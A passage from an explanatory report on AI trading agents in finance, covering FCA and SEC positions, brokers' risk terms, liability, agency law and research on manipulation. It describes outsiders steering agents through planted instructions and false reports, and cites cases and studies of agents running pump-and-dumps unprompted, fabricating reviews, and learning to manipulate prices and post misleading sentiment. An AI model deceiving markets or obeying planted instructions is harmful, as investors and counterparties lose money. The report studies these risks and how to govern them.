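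Their separate discussion of market abuse is mostly about people's own AI. In one example, a firm tells its agents to increase its holdings, and they start a pump-and-dump unprompted. In another, a swarm of agents invents thousands of reviews, social media posts and support tickets to make a shell company look real. Other people's trading agents could easily be the audience for such a campaign. The document describes possible futures rather than giving guidance, so it places no duties on anyone.

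The Bank of England has also focused on what trading models might do on their own. Its Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without any human intending it.

In October, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the City of London that technology had magnified the risk of market abuse (Investment Week, *FCA chief*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) describes a draft of the speech, in which Rathi pointed to decentralised finance, round-the-clock trading and threats that begin outside the FCA's remit but harm markets inside it. He wanted AI agents to help staff review cases, while human specialists would still judge possible AI-driven manipulation. In a June speech, he had said that the FCA was exploring agents as a "first responder"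 for monitoring wholesale markets, where it handles a billion rows of data a day (FCA, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*).

The FCA does not plan special rules for AI. *The Mills Review*, which it commissioned, concluded in July that the arrival of consumers' own agents was no reason to rush into writing any. The agents were already trading by then, and Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* cites a count of at least ten brokers and software suppliers that connected AI agents to customers' live accounts in the first half of 2026.

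On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) summarises them as mainly about authorisation, consumer protection and payments. Firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with a customer's agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. Being able to tell would help an investigator separate agents' orders from people's.

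## What account holders, brokers and AI developers answer for

When investigators cannot find the person who steered an AI agent, the agent's owner usually bears the loss. In the mining example, most of the owners' money went to other shareholders who sold during the rise and can keep it because they did nothing wrong. Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, but the agents paid the same prices as everyone else. An owner who wants compensation therefore has to seek it from her broker or the company that developed the AI model.

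### What the brokers' terms leave with the customer

Finder compared five firms' terms in August 2026 and found that all five put the risk of trading decisions on the customer.

| Product | What the customer accepts |
|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | All risk for the trades an agent makes |
| Public Agents | Sole responsibility for judging whether a strategy is suitable and for checking the instructions |
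| SoFi Composer | The final decision on every trade |
| Coinbase for Agents | Full responsibility for trading, on outputs that may be inaccurate |
| Webull's MCP server | Sole responsibility for checking orders, with no claim on Webull for losses from AI-directed decisions |

Robinhood adds that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the outside agents that customers connect. According to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did. This could help an owner whose agent obeyed a planted instruction to buy something she never wanted. It would do little if she had asked for undervalued mining shares and the agent was manipulated into buying a particular mining share, because the purchase would appear to match her request. It is also unclear how Robinhood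 would see a customer's instructions to an outside agent, since it does not receive that conversation.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) does not insure investors against this kind of loss, though many assume it does. SIPC pays up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 for cash, when a broker fails and customers' assets go missing. The owner of a steered agent still has a solvent broker and still holds the shares. SIPC does not cover a fall in their value or losses from bad advice. It also does not cover cryptocurrency held through Robinhood.

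Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the act or with FINRA's rules, so Robinhood must still watch for manipulative trading whatever terms its customers have accepted. But courts generally do not let customers sue a broker just for breaking a FINRA rule. Robinhood's customers also have to take disputes to arbitrators, who rarely explain their decisions. Even if some owners win compensation, other owners and brokers may learn little about the law from their cases.

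### The letter of 23 June

Seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions about trading by AI agents (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). Some accounts list eight signatories because the press release, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), also includes Brittany Pettersen, whose name is not on the letter.

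The lawmakers come closest to describing steering in their twelfth question, where they ask whether the SEC has assessed the risk that agents will act on manipulated information, prompt injections, social media rumours, outdated facts or facts the model has made up. In the eleventh, they ask whether agents trained on similar data could contribute to herding or market manipulation. The two questions cover most of what a manipulator needs, but the lawmakers do not describe an outsider who plants the information in order to trade against the agents.

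The lawmakers also asked what liability developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, and when a developer must register as a broker or investment adviser. They asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any of its duties. Finally, they asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as position limits and transaction logs, and whether Congress needed to change the law.

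The letter urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' prediction software, which the agency had withdrawn in June 2025. That proposal would have done little about steering, because it dealt with firms that put their own interests ahead of their customers', whereas a steered agent serves a stranger's interests.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai blog, 2026) found no public reply two weeks after that date, and none had appeared by early December. The SEC may have replied privately. It was not obliged to reply, since a letter from members of the minority party is only a request.

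Atkins had given part of an answer before the letter arrived. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), a speech published in May, he said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. As elmerdata.ai points out, this settles who is responsible only when a broker supplies the agent. If a broker provides the account, a developer provides the model and a customer connects the two, it is not obvious which of them deployed the tool.

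### The case for leaving brokers' duties as they are

One view is that a trade made by an AI agent is the customer's own. On this view, the agent is like a spreadsheet or newsletter that the customer has chosen to rely on, and the broker's existing duties apply unchanged. Ruppert of FINRA notes that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology neutral. Debevoise likewise says that firms that use AI to advise customers cannot excuse a bad recommendation by blaming the software.

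A broker has limited duties when customers make their own decisions. It must seek the best reasonably available price and look for manipulation, but it does not have to judge whether a purchase is wise. In *de Kwiatkowski v. Bear Stearns* (2002), the Second Circuit overturned a $111.5 million jury award to a currency speculator, holding that his broker had no general duty to monitor an account he controlled or to warn him about its risks.

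The main argument for this position is that it treats investors the same whether or not they use an AI agent. Investors who read the false Emulex press release and sold near the bottom could not recover their losses from their brokers. It would be odd if an investor could recover hers because software had read the release for her.

### The case for new duties

The comparison with a newsletter is weaker when the broker has built the connection and encouraged customers to use it. Robinhood publishes the tools that agents call, suggests that customers ask for "little-known tickers", and earns money when customers trade. It can also see hundreds of agents converging on one obscure share, which no single customer can. A broker in that position can prevent some losses more easily than its customers can.

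The argument is stronger for agents inside a broker's own app. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested its in-app agent before release, calls the agent a "first-party experience". Robinhood supplied the tools, skills and memory, and an Anthropic model generated the output. The agreement describes that output as neither advice nor a recommendation. But regulators look at what a firm does as well as how it labels it, and an agent that studies a customer's portfolio and proposes a particular share is doing something very close to recommending it.

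A broker that makes a recommendation must act in the customer's best interest under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which requires reasonable care. A human broker who recommended a 20-cent mining stock because of one unconfirmed report would probably breach that duty. Coinbase has accepted a similar duty for one product, Coinbase Advisor. Finder reports that this product is separate from Coinbase for Agents, is registered as an investment adviser, and needs the customer's approval before it acts. Coinbase still tells Advisor customers that they are fully responsible for their own trading.

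#### Developers

An investment adviser is someone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that publishers who give every reader the same advice are not investment advisers. A model with access to a customer's holdings gives more personal advice than those publishers do, but its developer may charge a flat monthly fee for a product that most people use for other tasks, such as writing emails. Debevoise thinks that anyone who designs or sells an agent for placing other people's trades could count as a broker. That description fits a company selling a trading agent better than one selling a general-purpose model.

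In an April 2026 statement, SEC staff addressed a related question, whether providers of software for trading crypto-asset securities must register as brokers. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026) lists the staff's 12 conditions for operating without registration, including that the software exercises no discretion. The staff offered no relief from registration to providers who recommend investments or route orders. Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026) concludes that the risk of being a broker depends on conduct, such as nudging users towards particular assets. An agent that chooses its owner's trades would not qualify for the relief, but the statement leaves open whether its developer, its owner's broker or nobody would have to register.

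Registration would not guarantee compensation either. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that clients who sue under the Investment Advisers Act can cancel their contract and recover their fees, but would need a state-law claim to recover trading losses. Negligence claims are difficult too, because American courts usually refuse damages for purely financial losses unless the parties had a contract or a special relationship. When developers do have a contract, they commonly use it to limit their liability. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover injury, property damage and lost data, not trading losses.

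### What agency law offers

Courts have long dealt with people who make mistakes while acting for others. Suppose the owner had hired a human assistant to trade for her. If he had obeyed a stranger's note to buy a token, he would have exceeded his authority, because he had no good reason to think she wanted it. The broker could usually still hold her to the purchase, since she had told it to accept his orders, but she could then sue him. If he had instead bought mining shares after reading a false report, he would have acted within his authority and would owe her money only if he had been careless.

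This reasoning fails for an AI agent because the law does not count software as an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition of agency, under which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under her control. Software is not a person and cannot agree to anything. It owes its owner no duty of loyalty and has no money to pay damages. The owner is still bound by the trade, but she has no agent to sue, and a human agent would have been the only defendant clearly responsible to her.

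Kolt finds agency law more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for fixing it. For example, an agent may have information its owner lacks or interpret its instructions too broadly. An employer can offer a human assistant a bonus, check his work or take him to court, but these remedies work poorly on AI agents, which may act too quickly to supervise and for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal arrangements that would make agents' activity visible and settle who is liable for it.

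### Manipulation that no person intended

A trading program can learn to manipulate a market without anyone telling it to. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours the actions that earn more, which may include manipulation.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested this in a simulated market where a trade of v units permanently moves the price by

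θ × v^0.1

with θ a constant. Small trades have a disproportionate effect under this formula. Twenty purchases of one unit each raise the price by 20θ, while a single sale of 20 units lowers it by only about 1.35θ. Trading quickly also costs extra, so a manipulator has to keep her orders small.

The program trained for 500 rounds of 21 steps. It could buy or sell at every step but had to end each round owning nothing, so it could not profit by simply holding a share that rose. It learned to buy during the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last. When random price movements were moderate, this strategy made a profit and beat a conventional method that was given the right formula but had to estimate the constants from the same amount of data.

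The result is weaker than it sounds. When random movements were as large as those of Microsoft's shares in April 2018, no method made a statistically reliable profit, even one given the exact formula and constants. The researchers' reward formula also rewarded the program for buying, which pushed it towards buying first. When they reversed the sign, it sold first. They also chose a formula that makes manipulation possible, and their simulation had no other traders who could respond. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite an earlier simulation with other traders, by Mizuta (2020), in which a program that evolved by trial and error arrived at a pump-and-dump strategy against traders who followed price trends.

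The closest case to steering is the trading program in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, which learned to influence another trader through social media posts. It was rewarded for the percentage change in its portfolio, not for honesty, and nobody had asked it to mislead anyone. But its designer had given it a separate control for how positive or negative its posts sounded, and a small Llama model wrote them to match. This made the strategy much easier to discover than it would be for an ordinary trading program.

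American law has trouble with such cases because most bans on manipulation require scienter. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) quotes Atkins as saying that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium", but that does not help when the law defines the misconduct partly by what somebody intended. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) observes that the CFTC's rules on spoofing and manipulation raise the same difficulty and its 2024 guidance on AI did not resolve it. A developer who saw the program manipulating prices in tests and released it anyway would probably be reckless, but an owner who switched it on and never looked at its trades might not be.

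Regulators can punish poor controls without having to prove intent. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody had meant to disrupt the market, but the SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards under Rule 15c3-5. That rule applies to brokers, so it would not cover a customer or a developer whose program manipulated a price by accident.

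### Liability without intent

Some scholars would decide liability without asking what a program's user intended. In work that Kolt cites, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) propose judging the people and companies behind AI by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. Mihailis Diamantis (2023) would treat an algorithm as a company's employee when the company controls and benefits from it. Anat Lior (2020) favors a form of strict liability, under which a person must pay for harm even if they were not careless or dishonest. She draws on the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work.

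Strict liability could punish the wrong people if it depended only on whose orders moved the price. In the mining example, those orders came from the 200 owners, who were the victims. The Robinhood agreement for employee testers comes close to this result by making them fully responsible for any manipulative trading by the agent, whether or not they intended it. A contract with a broker cannot decide whom the SEC may prosecute, but it could leave an owner whose agent was steered without a claim against the broker. A fairer rule would apply only to someone whose own program created the false price and who profited from it.

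Another objection to making brokers or developers compensate the owners of steered agents is that it could deter useful products. Atkins warns that regulators can suffocate innovation with costs and uncertainty. A broker that had to cover losses from every steered trade might limit agents to large companies or stop accepting outside agents. Large developers could pay occasional claims, but a small firm or a volunteer who gives software away might not be able to. Owners would also have less reason to supervise their agents, and some would blame ordinary losses on manipulation.

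Credit cards show that a product can survive while protecting its customers. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which gives banks a strong reason to detect fraud. But a bank can usually tell whether its customer made a purchase, while a broker asked to refund a trade that an agent was manipulated into making would have to establish what the agent had read, whether that information was false, and how much of the loss it had caused.

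A narrower rule would make a broker pay only if it had failed to provide specified safeguards, such as the order limits and transaction logs in the lawmakers' letter. Brokers could estimate the cost of this rule in advance, and an owner would have to prove only that a safeguard was missing and that it would have prevented her loss. She would still bear the loss if the broker had provided every required safeguard and the false report worked anyway.
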